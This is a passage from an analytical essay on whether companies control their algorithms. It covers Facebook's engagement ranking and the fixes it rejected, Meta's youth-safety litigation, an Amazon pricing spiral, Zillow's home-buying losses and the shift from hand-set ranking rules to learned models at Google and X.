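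Some remedies were easy to apply. At the end of 2019 an angry reaction still earned as many points as a heart. Facebook later cut it to 1.5 points, and in September 2020 told staff that it would soon count for nothing. The staff who proposed that change had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable". The model that predicted anger might have been hard to understand, but employees could negotiate how much an angry reaction increased a post's reach.

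Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied to Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, many of which had been growing for decades. He is probably right, but a company can worsen existing divisions. A spokeswoman told Metz that Facebook had already ranked by likes, comments and shares before 2018, had tested several versions of the new scale and kept updating it.

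### Predicted reshares

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original author. His colleagues later focused on "downstream MSI", a part of the ranking formula that raised a post's score if the software predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed from user to user.

In an invented example, a woman is unlikely to respond to a rumour about a local school, so her own probable actions add only 0.5 to its score. But the software predicts that if she shares the rumour, her friends and their friends will argue about it, and adds 2 points for that. Those predicted arguments raise the rumour's score to 2.5, so she sees it above her cousin's holiday photograph, which scores 1.5.

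In early tests, removing this boost from civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook removed it for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, then proposed to Zuckerberg that the company go further. According to her memo of April 2020, he was open to testing the idea but did not think Facebook could apply it broadly. She wrote, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact," meaning a substantial loss of the engagement that Facebook had designed the score to produce.

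His refusal mattered most outside the United States. Software could remove the boost from civic posts only if it recognised them, and it did this badly in many of the countries that Facebook considered at risk of violence. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal announcement, describes a month-long test in those countries of three measures that applied regardless of a post's subject: slowing down posts that were spreading fast, demoting posts that had already been reshared more than once, and removing the downstream boost from everything. Staff had already used the second measure in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, and wrote that such measures caught more dangerous content in a crisis than anything else they had.

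In August 2021, more than a year after Stepanov's memo, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of feed ranking, said the drawbacks of relying on engagement now outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects.

Facebook had moved faster when MSI hurt its own usage figures. In April 2018 it found that the new ranking was reducing daily users of its Android app in India. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it mixed MSI with more recommended video. Lost users are easier to count than falsehoods, which explains some of the difference in speed, but not why Facebook held back a measure that its staff had already tested and used.

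### Posts that were "bad for the world"

In 2020 Facebook asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and found that posts seen by many people were more likely to be called bad. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that engineers then trained a model to predict which posts users would judge bad for the world, and moved those posts down the feed. People saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. Executives closely watched this figure, which the company called "sessions". An internal summary read: "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions".

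The team tried again, demoting more posts but less strongly. More objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, sessions and time spent held steady, and Facebook approved that version.

The summary, as Roose and colleagues report it, includes no figures for the lost sessions, so outsiders can't compare the improvement Facebook gave up with the number of visits it saved. It does show that the model could find the posts and that demoting them worked. Facebook's spokesman Joe Osborne replied that the company never changes the feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent, and that the newspaper's informants had no authority over decisions. His first claim is consistent with the summary, which suggests only that time spent was one reason among several.

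The same article describes two other proposals that the company limited or dropped. One would have told people afterwards that they had interacted with false news. The other would have demoted "hate bait", posts that provoke hateful comments without breaking the rules. People who knew of the discussions said that policy staff had worried about the effect on right-wing publishers and users. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, denied this. He said the notices had worked less well than Facebook had hoped, and that hostile users could have got a publisher's posts demoted by filling them with toxic comments. His second objection is a good one, since anyone could use such a fix against an innocent page, and the number of sessions doesn't measure that harm.

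### A feed with almost no ranking

In February 2018 a Facebook researcher tested something close to switching off the ranking formula, for 0.05 per cent of users. Kantrowitz's *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (2021) reported the results, and Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) recounted them the next day. The users in the experiment commented and liked much less, hid 50 per cent more posts and saw twice as many posts from public pages they did not follow. They also spent longer scrolling for something interesting, so they saw more advertisements and earned Facebook more money.

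Facebook continued to rank the feed, although a company that cared only about this month's revenue would have kept the unranked version. It may have wanted to please users, or expected annoyed users to leave eventually, which would also have cost it money. The result counts against the simplest account of the company's greed, in which every choice that makes users' feeds worse is made for money.

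A test on so few people shows little about what would happen if everyone lost the ranked feed. *Equilibrium effects 3*, by a former social media company employee writing as squidgetx, makes this point about a similar internal experiment. The 0.05 per cent in Facebook's test were still reading what publishers and politicians wrote for the other 99.95 per cent, whose feeds continued to reward outrage. If no feeds had rewarded outrage, the Polish party might have gone back to posting about policy.

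Andrew Guess and his co-authors worked with Facebook's researchers on a longer test around the 2020 American election, published in Science in 2023. For three months, volunteers saw posts in chronological order. They spent less time on Facebook and Instagram and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes hardly changed. This test has the same difficulty, because everyone else kept the ranked feed.

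The ranked feed changed while the volunteers went without it. A few days after the vote, with false claims of fraud spreading, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to Facebook's secret scores for the quality of news publishers. Roose and colleagues report that CNN and NPR became more visible, while strongly partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less so. Some employees asked to keep this "nicer news feed", but Rosen said that Facebook had never planned to make it permanent. Facebook could therefore not only turn ranking off but also adjust it to calm the feed within days, and later undo the change.

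### Where steering was hard

Facebook's demotions of bad posts sometimes had little effect. The Washington Post reported in October 2021, from Haugen's documents, that post scores had no upper limit. Staff used to demote a bad post by halving its score. If most posts in a feed score about 300, halving a score of 400 puts that post below the others, but a post that scores a million still has 500,000 after halving and stays at the top. Demotion was therefore least likely to affect the posts that had spread most, and staff could believe they had dealt with a post whose position had not changed.

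In the terms Chin and colleagues use, the control loop was broken at its last step, where the system senses what an intervention has changed. This is better evidence for the loss-of-control view than any refusal, because the people concerned had tried to make the post sink. Engineers could also repair the fault once they knew about it, by capping the scores or moving posts down a fixed number of places.

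Other demotions did work. *Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites*, an independent study, found that engagement per post fell significantly after a website or group published two or more links that fact-checkers rated false.

Some problems were more fundamental than a missing cap. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that the company didn't understand how the 2018 change might backfire. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, concludes that employees thought ranking was too complex ever to get right. Facebook was also far better at predicting who would comment on a post than at making people want to write one. It tried for years to reverse the decline in people's own posts, and had good reason to, but never succeeded.

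So Facebook's control varied by goal. It could not produce meaningful conversation on demand, and at first it did not see what its substitute measure would reward. But by 2020 it could reduce the spread of false posts with a method it had already tested.

### Fixes weighed in the youth-harm cases

Hundreds of school districts, along with states and families, have sued Meta and other companies over harm to young users. Their lawyers have shown judges and juries internal estimates and emails. This evidence, too, often concerns a fix the company had considered.

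*Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), which school districts filed in a federal court in California in November 2025, cites Meta's own forecasts of what would happen if Instagram made teenagers' accounts private by default, according to a summary by AllMind. Instagram would lose about 1.5 million teenage users a month, and teenagers would be spared 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day. For each user lost, teenagers would be spared 3.6 unwanted interactions a day, or more than 100 a month. The plaintiffs selected these figures from documents that Meta interprets differently. Still, Meta introduced Teen Accounts, which are private by default, in 2024, so it was able to make the change.

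Another allegation in the brief involves no forecast. KOAA's *Unsealed court docs allege Meta knew for years about harms* reports that Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and wellbeing, testified that an account could commit 16 violations for prostitution and sexual solicitation before being suspended on the 17th. This is the same kind of threshold as Uber Eats's 85 per cent, although the people who set this one were being lenient.

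Meta restricted beauty filters and then lifted the restrictions. Zuckerberg testified in Los Angeles that the company had temporarily paused filters that imitate plastic surgery after outsiders warned of harm to girls, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*. Daily Journal's *Instagram chief pressed on growth versus teen safety at trial* (2026) describes internal emails, shown to jurors, warning that lifting the restrictions could put growth ahead of teenagers' safety. The Tech Oversight Project's *Historic Zuckerberg Testimony Exposes The Truth* (2026), a statement by a group that campaigns against the large technology companies, claims that all of Meta's own experts wanted a ban. No learned model prevented one, because the company could add or remove filters as it liked.

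Sometimes Meta chose a narrower fix. Lee (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Adam Mosseri's words used against them in never-before-seen videos*, reports that Instagram kept recommending teenagers' accounts to adults despite worries about sexual exploitation. The company had identified adults who seemed more likely to cause trouble and stopped recommending teenagers to them. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, called this "proportional risk mitigation". As with the posts that were bad for the world, the company kept most of the activity and accepted some of the harm. Mosseri said, correctly, that some people on a service with over two billion users will see problematic content whatever Instagram does, but that doesn't settle how much they should see.

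The Oakland trial of August 2026 produced evidence about what the people in charge knew. The Next Web's *'The young ones are the best ones'* describes a 2021 survey in which 13 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances within one week. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had advised Instagram on wellbeing, told the court that Meta was "incredible at taking a metric and reducing it." If he is right, the company could also have reduced unwanted sexual advances by making that a goal.

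Other exhibits suggest that warnings were sometimes weakened before they reached executives. In 2023 Instagram employees complained to one another that company lawyers had removed important safety information from material meant for Mosseri, according to MLex (2026). Daily Journal's *Instagram chief pressed on efforts to limit 'exposure' to teen safety concerns* (2026) reports that messages about the editing of one presentation mentioned "litigation risk". If Mosseri never saw a finding, he couldn't have refused the fix for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that he was still in a position to understand if he could have asked for the original slides. In Ladle's case the engineer and the manager merely failed to talk, but here somebody in the company seems to have preferred that the information not reach Mosseri.

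Meta disputes most of this. Its lawyer told the Oakland court that nobody denies that some users struggle, but that research shows no clear link between teenagers' use of the apps and worse wellbeing. The states cited a survey in which one teenager in five felt worse after using the apps, but 41 per cent felt positively. Zuckerberg rejected the claim that Meta's algorithm exists simply to maximise engagement. The company also points to its spending on safety and security, and a Facebook memo from the time of Haugen's disclosures mentions more than 40,000 people working in these areas. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $17 billion and strengthen child safety on its apps, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). A spokesperson has since said that the company stands by its record, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen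 in social media depression trial* (2026).

Even if Meta is right about whether Instagram makes teenagers ill, the decisions about private accounts, filters and the 17th violation were its own to make.

### News falls by 78 per cent

From 2021 Facebook showed people less news and politics, and researchers outside the company could see the results. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) covers more than five million posts by 40 American news organisations and almost 8 billion reactions to them, using reactions as a proxy for how many people saw a post. Reactions to news fell by about 78 per cent between 2021 and 2024, although the publishers did not post less and visits to a sample of their websites remained fairly stable.

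Talaga and colleagues compared news with 21 other pages, including those of Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League. Reactions to these pages rose by 78 per cent over the same period, so Facebook's users had not simply lost interest in the site. The comparison probably exaggerates the cut somewhat, because a feed that shows less news has more room for posts from other pages. But even without this comparison, news organisations lost most of their reactions on Facebook while people were still reading them elsewhere.

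In January 2025 Meta dropped the policy, and reactions to news rose again, especially for low-quality sources, which the cut had also hurt most. The data end that February, and the recovery had begun around the November election, so some of it may reflect interest in politics. Still, both the fall and the rise look like results that the platform's owner chose.

Facebook had far more success reducing news than it had with its 2018 plan to encourage worthwhile conversations. It had no way to measure those conversations, so it counted comments instead. To reduce news, it only had to recognise the pages that publish it and lower their scores, and nobody needed to write anything different. A platform's owner may have nearly complete control over how much of some category people see, but much less over how they behave when they see it.

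### What a refused fix proves

Zuckerberg's reported answer to Stepanov is strong evidence because Facebook had already applied the same change to civic and health posts. Staff had tested it, and Zuckerberg, who had authority over it, judged the likely loss of engagement too great. The same is true of the first "bad for the world" model. In neither case does anyone appear to have told him or his executives that the fix was impossible.

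A refusal proves less about how much good the fix would have done. Staff tested their proposals on small groups for short periods, and publishers who had learned to provoke comments might have learned to get round the new rules too. A refusal also doesn't prove that the person refusing was free to accept. Zuckerberg may have feared that users who opened Facebook less would open a rival's app more, in which case what Facebook stood to lose by accepting the fix depended partly on its rivals.

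Many fixes never get far enough to be rejected. BNN Bloomberg's *Facebook hobbled team tasked with stemming harmful content* quotes an employee who had repeatedly seen promising ideas "prematurely stifled or severely constrained." Haugen said that a data scientist might abandon a change that would improve Facebook in the long run if it could not show results within three or six months. Nobody then has to reject the change, and no memo records what Facebook would have given up to make it. Executives could still have changed this by rewarding slower work, but only if they had noticed that the proposals were missing.

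## When companies did not foresee what their systems would do

A company can refuse to fix only the harms it knows about. When Facebook's staff chose new point values for ranking posts in January 2018, they apparently did not expect the feed to favour quarrels, so its executives could not yet have refused to fix that problem.

To foresee a result is to expect it, with a roughly correct idea of its size and likelihood, early enough to prepare for it. Control is the ability to reach a goal reliably, and a company can be surprised fairly often and still have it. Suppose that one evening Ladle's software keeps sending couriers down a street that a festival has closed. Nobody foresaw this, but a dispatcher who sees the couriers bunching up on a map can mark the street as closed and fix the problem within a minute. If nobody looks at the map until morning, the firm loses a night's trade. The harm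 depends on how soon somebody notices and whether anyone can undo what the software has already done.

### A book about flies

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print reference book from 1992. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, offered new copies, the cheaper for $1,730,045.91. The next day both sellers were asking nearly $2.8 million.

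Amazon let other retailers set their prices with algorithms that took rivals' prices into account, as The Register (2011) reported. By watching the page, Eisen worked out the two sellers' rules, as he recounted in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Once a day profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later bordeebook's program set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by

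0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

which is a rise of about 26.8 per cent. After *n* rounds, a book that started at $100 costs $100 × 1.2684ⁿ. That comes to about $1,080 after ten rounds, $11,600 after twenty and $125,000 after thirty. The price passes a million dollars in the 39th round, because log(10,000) ÷ log(1.2684) is about 38.7. At one round a day, this takes less than six weeks.

Neither rule would have done this alone. If profnath's owner had typed in $100 and left it there, bordeebook's program would have set a price of $127.06 and stopped. The prices climbed because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1, and each seller knew only one of them. Eisen guessed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than everyone else. He suspected that bordeebook had no copy and was relying on its better customer ratings to attract an order, so its price had to be far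 enough above profnath's to cover buying the book from somebody else. Both policies were reasonable, and the first was common. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, quotes the Financial Times on sellers whose software kept their prices a fixed amount below a rival's, such as exactly $1.

The more expensive copy reached $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody there had noticed. That correction soon brought bordeebook's price down too, to $134.97, which is again 1.27059 times profnath's. If the climb began near $100 and continued at the pace Eisen saw, nobody at either business had looked at the listing for about seven weeks.

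The price climb did almost no harm. The sellers missed a chance to sell a new copy to Eisen's laboratory, and readers could still buy a used one. Either seller could have ended the climb on any day, and a line of code blocking prices above $500 would have stopped it in the seventh round. No sales target pushed the price up, and both programs followed their instructions. The sellers did not foresee how their rules would combine, and then did not check. They recovered control as soon as one of them looked, so the case illustrates poor foresight much better than it illustrates lost control.

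### How Zillow priced a house

Zillow, the company behind the most visited property website in the United States, started a business called Zillow Offers in 2018 that bought homes for cash, repaired them lightly and resold them. *What Went Wrong With Zillow?*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Parker and Putzier (2021), describes how Zillow set its offers. An algorithm predicted what a home would be worth in a few months, and Zillow offered the owner a sum that left room for repairs and a profit. The company aimed for a profit of no more than 2 per cent, so that owners would not feel cheated, and expected to earn most of its money from fees and from services such as title insurance. More than 100 analysts checked the algorithm's prices against recent sales of similar homes.

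A 2 per cent margin leaves little room for error. Suppose Zillow pays $400,000 for a house it expects to sell for $408,000, and its fees cover all other costs. If the house sells for $395,760, 3 per cent below the forecast, Zillow loses $4,240. Zillow said its published estimates for homes on the market had a median error of about 2 per cent, so half were off by more than that. Those were estimates of the current price, and Zillow had to predict a later one.

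Some of these errors would cancel out over many purchases, but an error in the forecast for the whole market would skew the estimate for every house in the same direction. Homeowners can also turn down offers that are too low and will probably accept ones that are too high, so Zillow would tend to end up with the houses it had overvalued.

In early 2021 prices rose faster than the models had predicted. Zillow made more than twice the profit it expected on the homes it already owned, but many owners refused its new offers because they were too low. It bought 1,856 homes in the first quarter, about 620 a month. Rich Barton, a co-founder who had returned as chief executive in 2019, had set a goal of 5,000 a month by 2024, according to the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), which investors filed after the business failed. Zillow was also falling behind its main rival, Opendoor.

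### Project Ketchup

That spring, Joshua Swift, the senior vice president of Zillow Offers, told a meeting, "This is code red," according to someone who attended. Zillow then drew up Project Ketchup, a plan to buy more homes faster. Staff took the name as a pun on catching up with Opendoor.

People familiar with the plan told Parker and Putzier that Zillow had changed its system to add money to its analysts' prices automatically. One addition, the "gross pricing overlay", could raise an offer by up to 7 per cent. Analysts whose job was to confirm prices found that the company routinely overruled them. BloombergQuint reports that Zillow had already cut back its human checks under Barton to get offers out faster.

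Purchases rose to 3,805 homes in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third. Some employees complained in meetings and on Slack, the company's messaging service. They say that managers mostly ignored them or told them the model was working as intended. An employee in southern California said that Zillow was buying 74 per cent of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, although executives wanted between 50 and 60 per cent. "No one pumped the brakes," the employee told Business Insider (Inman, 2021). Barton later said that, across the whole business, only 10 per cent of the people who asked for an offer and eventually sold their homes sold to Zillow. The employee may have been describing only one region in one busy summer.

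Zillow could not resell the homes as fast as it bought them. It sold only 3,032 in the third quarter, according to Michigan Public (2021), so its stock grew by 6,648 homes in three months, just as price rises were slowing. Builders and materials were scarce everywhere that year. The investors allege that Zillow made its own shortage worse by cutting what it paid contractors, who then turned down its jobs.

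On 18 October Zillow stopped agreeing to new purchases for the rest of the year and blamed a backlog of renovations. On 2 November it announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its staff, or roughly 2,000 jobs by Parker and Putzier's count. Zillow Group (2021) reported writing down the value of its homes by about $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. The home-buying division lost $422 million before tax that quarter, while the older business of advertising and selling leads to estate agents made $130 million.

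Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had not yet bought. It had stopped making offers but still had to complete the purchases it had agreed to. Unlike the booksellers, who could undo seven weeks of neglect by changing a number, Zillow's executives could only prevent further mistakes.

### The forecast or the target

Barton blamed the forecasts, telling shareholders, "Our observed error rate has been far more volatile than we ever expected possible." He said the errors made Zillow look like a trader betting on house prices with borrowed money. A slight cooling of the market had already cut the value of some homes by 7 per cent, and a company with three or four times as many homes might not have survived such a fall. Zillow also concluded that prices were too hard to forecast six months or more ahead and that the business needed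 too much capital, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*.

Employees said the cause was a purchasing target. They said managers raised the algorithm's prices because those prices did not bring in enough homes.

Zillow's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the US Supreme Court to hear its appeal in the investors' case, instead describes the changes as manual adjustments meant to make the algorithm more accurate. This is plausible for the spring of 2021, when the forecasts were too low and an addition would have corrected them. But the same addition does harm once the market cools, unless somebody removes it. Parker and Putzier report that Opendoor and other competitors had begun to ease back on prices and volume in Phoenix by September, while Zillow was paying $65,000 more than the median home price there.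 The comparison is imperfect, because Zillow may have been buying larger houses.

Zillow had aimed for a profit of up to 2 per cent, but by the autumn it expected to sell its homes at a loss of 5 to 7 per cent, a shortfall of roughly 7 to 9 points. If every offer had included the full 7 per cent addition, the additions would explain nearly all of the shortfall. If they averaged 3 per cent, the other 4 to 6 points would have to come from forecasts that were too high or from the cost of holding and repairing the homes. Parker and Putzier give the maximum addition but not the average, so their account doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

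The target raised the number of homes Zillow bought as well as the price of each. The $304 million write-down, spread over the 9,680 homes that Zillow bought in the third quarter, comes to about $31,000 a home. At the same loss per home, Zillow would have lost about $58 million in a quarter with only 1,856 purchases. Even if the forecasts caused the whole error, the managers' decision to grow made the loss about five times as large.

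Courts have not decided between these accounts. The investors claim that Zillow misled them by crediting its better models for the rise in purchases without mentioning the additions. Zillow answers in its *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (2026) that the models did improve, though not by enough to make the business viable. In August 2024 a federal judge allowed the investors to sue as a group, and an appeals court upheld that decision a year later, according to the rulings in Zillow Group's *Appendix* (2026). Zillow petitioned the Supreme Court on 5 June 2026, according to the docket for *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026). Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* reports a trial date of September 2027. The jury will have to decide what Zillow should have told its shareholders, but its verdict may not settle why Zillow lost the money.

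### Owners hurt by their own systems

Zillow's shareholders and staff bore most of the loss. The company's market value fell from a peak of $48.35 billion in February 2021 to about $16 billion in November. Some people who sold their homes to Zillow did well. Local agents had advised Karin and George Dorsett of Winter Springs, Florida, to list their house at $440,000, though they said it might fetch more. Zillow paid them just over $450,000 and charged a 0.1 per cent fee, while one broker had planned to charge 5 per cent. Karin Dorsett told the Journal they were very glad they had sold to Zillow.

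The Zillow case suggests that owners do not always gain from such systems. Zillow had far more data than the Dorsetts, wrote the software and set the terms, yet the Dorsetts came out ahead. The case also comes closer than Google's weak query numbers did to counting against the owner-power view, because Zillow cared about the harm, worked on its forecasts and eventually switched the system off.

However, for most of the summer Zillow could have removed the additions, listened to its analysts or bought fewer homes. The analysts noticed the overpayment months before the company acted, but they had no authority to change the system, and the people who did were looking at the number of purchases. Ladle has the same gap between the engineer who knows about the hills and the manager who closes the accounts. Zillow's rivals Opendoor and Offerpad stayed in the business and reported record revenue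 that quarter, but both also made net losses, so their survival is weak evidence that a better-run Zillow Offers would have been profitable.

If Barton is right that no available model could have forecast well enough, closing may have been the only sensible choice. But in that case Zillow failed because of the housing market, which it had never controlled. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, a company cannot lose control of a goal that was never plausible, and forecasting prices to within 2 per cent half a year ahead, during a pandemic, may have been such a goal. Zillow's software kept following instructions throughout, including the instruction to add up to 7 per cent. Owners have a different problem when their systems keep misbehaving after they have found the fault and tried to correct it, or when their learned models have become too complex for them to trace an error.

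The speed and the commitments in these two cases support the loss-of-control view more than the surprises do. Profnath's program changed its price once a day, so people had weeks to notice. At one round of price changes a second, a $100 book would pass a million dollars in 39 seconds. A program buying at those prices, as Zillow was buying houses, could spend the money before a person opened the page, and an off switch would then protect only the money not yet spent.

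## From hand-tuned rules to learned models

Zillow's managers could have stopped much of the overpaying by deleting the addition of up to 7 per cent, because somebody had written it as a separate step. A learned model has few such steps. Over about fifteen years, the large platforms replaced many of their engineers' rules with parameters fitted to data, and some people infer that the firms now have less control over their systems.

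That inference treats understanding, predicting and repairing a system as one ability. Engineers have lost much of their ability to explain why a system produced a result, but less of their ability to predict what it will produce or to make it produce something else.

### From three numbers to one transformer

Two Facebook engineers, Ruchi Sanghvi and Ari Steinberg, described the company's early feed formula, EdgeRank, at its developer conference in 2010. Facebook called every interaction with a post an edge, including publishing it, liking it and commenting on it. For each edge the software multiplied three numbers: the viewer's affinity with the person who made the edge (*u*), a weight for the type of edge (*w*) and a decay factor that shrank as the edge got older (*d*). It then added up the products:

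score = Σ *u* × *w* × *d*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman's cousin posted a photograph yesterday, which scores 0.8 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.2. A friend commented on it an hour ago, which adds 0.6 × 2 × 0.9 = 1.08, for a total of 2.28. A shop she seldom visits posted a link a minute ago, which scores 0.2 × 2 × 1 = 0.4. An engineer could tell her in one sentence why the photograph came first. He could also calculate in advance that halving the weight on photographs would lower its score to 1.68 and leave it on top, but he could not calculate what publishers would post once they learned that comments counted.

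Feeds then began ranking posts by what a particular viewer would probably do with them, rather than by what people had already done. A learned model estimated the probability of each action and staff set the weight each action carried, as Facebook's did in 2018. Engineers can check whether the model is accurate on average even if they can't explain an individual prediction. If it predicts a 0.12 chance of a comment for each of 10,000 pairs of viewer and post, about 1,200 comments should follow.

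The number of inputs also grew. In 2013 Lars Backstrom of Facebook told Marketing Land that the feed's model had as many as 100,000 weights (McGee, *EdgeRank Is Dead*). By 2019 Twitter's ranking model used thousands of facts about the post, its author and the viewer, such as how recent the post was and whether it contained a picture (TensorFlow, 2019). Four years later the model had about 48 million parameters, and Twitter trained it continuously on what users did. Engineers could list the inputs, but if they looked into why a viewer saw an absurd post, they might find no single cause, only forty inputs that had each raised its ranking a little.

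X, formerly Twitter, has since gone further. In January 2026 it published code for a feed built around Phoenix, a transformer adapted from its sister company's chatbot, Grok. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most chatbots, relates each item in a sequence to the others. According to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*, Phoenix takes in the last 128 posts a user engaged with and predicts what the user will do with each new one. X wrote that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" and most of its rules of thumb. Meta is heading the same way. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors it was working on merging large language models with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram and its advertising.

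| Kind of system | What engineers can inspect | What they can predict | How they can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short formula | The whole calculation | Any post's score, by hand | Edit a term |
| Learned predictions, hand-set weights | The weights, but not the reasons for a prediction | How a new weight would reorder today's posts | Edit a weight or retrain |
| Thousands of inputs | The list of inputs and their average influence | Average behaviour, after testing | Add or remove an input, then test everything again |
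| One transformer | The user's history, the outputs, and any weights and filters applied afterwards | Average behaviour, after testing | Edit the weights and filters, or change the training data |

The table doesn't cover how millions of people will react to a change. Engineers have never been able to calculate that, even for a formula with three numbers.

### Why Google kept its signals simple

Google had the staff and data to move search to learned models early, but mostly chose not to. In February 2025 HJ Kim, an engineer there, spoke to lawyers from the US Department of Justice, who filed their notes of the call in United States v. Google. According to the notes, Google hand-crafted almost all its signals, the numbers that measure things about a page, such as how well its text matches the search. The exceptions were RankBrain and a later learned system, DeepRank. Kim said Google hand-crafted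 signals so that it would know what to fix if anything broke.

Google's "hand-crafted" scoring was based on data. Engineers fitted a curve to data such as clicks and the judgements of paid raters, then decided where the curve should bend. Suppose that a page's score rises with the number of sites linking to it and levels off at 10,000 links. If a dubious shop buys 9,000 links and climbs the results, an engineer can make the curve level off at 2,000 and know roughly which other pages will drop. Kim thought Microsoft's more complex learned systems were harder to repair, but he was talking about a competitor, and the notes are the lawyers' summary, not sworn testimony.

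Pandu Nayak, a vice president of search at Google, testified under oath in October 2023 that Google introduced RankBrain in 2015 and DeepRank in 2019. Because such models are expensive to run, he explained, Google applies RankBrain only to the top 20 or 30 results, after cheaper methods have narrowed the field. He thought it risky to hand all of ranking to a deep learning system because that would make it very hard to control. Limiting RankBrain to the top results also limits the damage from a bad prediction. It might put the fifth-best page first, but it can hardly promote a page that the older signals ranked 4,000th.

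Google's search engineers could explain any one hand-crafted signal, but they could not reliably predict the combined result. When Google first talked publicly about RankBrain, to Bloomberg in 2015, it described a test in which they looked at some pages and guessed which one Google would rank top. The engineers were right 70 per cent of the time, and RankBrain, a model that nobody could explain, was right 80 per cent of the time. The main advantage of crafting signals by hand was that engineers could find and fix faults.

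### What X published, and what it kept back

Twitter first published much of its ranking code in March 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* explains that the formula was a weighted sum of ten predicted probabilities. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. The most negative weights in ideasmarkit's *Twitter Ranking Factors & Process 2023* (2023) are −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report. The highest weight was 75, for a reply that the post's author then engaged with.

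The January 2026 code uses the same formula. Phoenix predicts 15 actions, including liking, replying, following the author and reporting the post, and separate software applies the weights. Later steps lower the scores of repeated posts by one author and adjust the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow. X had removed the hand-made inputs but kept the hand-set weights, and it withheld their values "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). When X updated the code in May, the programmer Björn Roberg tried to build it. The code referred to more than sixty settings by name, but the file that should have held their values was missing, he wrote in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile* (2026).

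According to Twitter, its 2023 system already used predicted probabilities to score posts. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz, told Engadget instead that the old system had used actual numbers of likes and shares, while the new one used Grok's guesses. The larger change was in the information used to make the predictions.

X published the working values on 13 August 2026. The table compares some of them, as reported by Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, with those from 2023.

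| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Copying the post's link | none | 20 |
| "Not interested", muting or blocking | −74 for negative feedback | −43.2, −58.8 and −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

Many users concluded that one report would cancel out 468 likes. The next day X's developers added a note saying that the weights multiply probabilities, not counts, and that a viewer is on average over a thousand times less likely to report a post than to like it. If a viewer has a 4 per cent chance of liking a post and one chance in 50,000 of reporting it, the like adds 0.02 to the score and the report subtracts less than 0.005.

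Anyone can now repeat the earlier sum for the neighbour's garden and the quarrel about parking permits. Counting shares as reposts, the quarrel scores 1.70 and the garden 0.43 under the 2023 weights, and 0.68 and 0.26 under the weights of August 2026. The quarrel still scores higher, by a smaller margin, and would lose its lead if the viewer had about one chance in 560 of reporting it. X's engineers can do this arithmetic for every weight they are thinking of changing, without knowing how Phoenix arrives at its probabilities. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reports that Musk announced two further changes to the feed on 20 October, so the August values may already be out of date.

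Other decisions have moved from the readable part to the unreadable one. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) studied X's 2025 update to its older code, some 615,000 lines. They traced each decision back from the finished feed until they found its source or could no longer follow it in the published files. In 13 places they could not follow it further because a model, list or setting was missing. The files included all 30 ranking weights, but each was set to a default of zero that the working system replaces.

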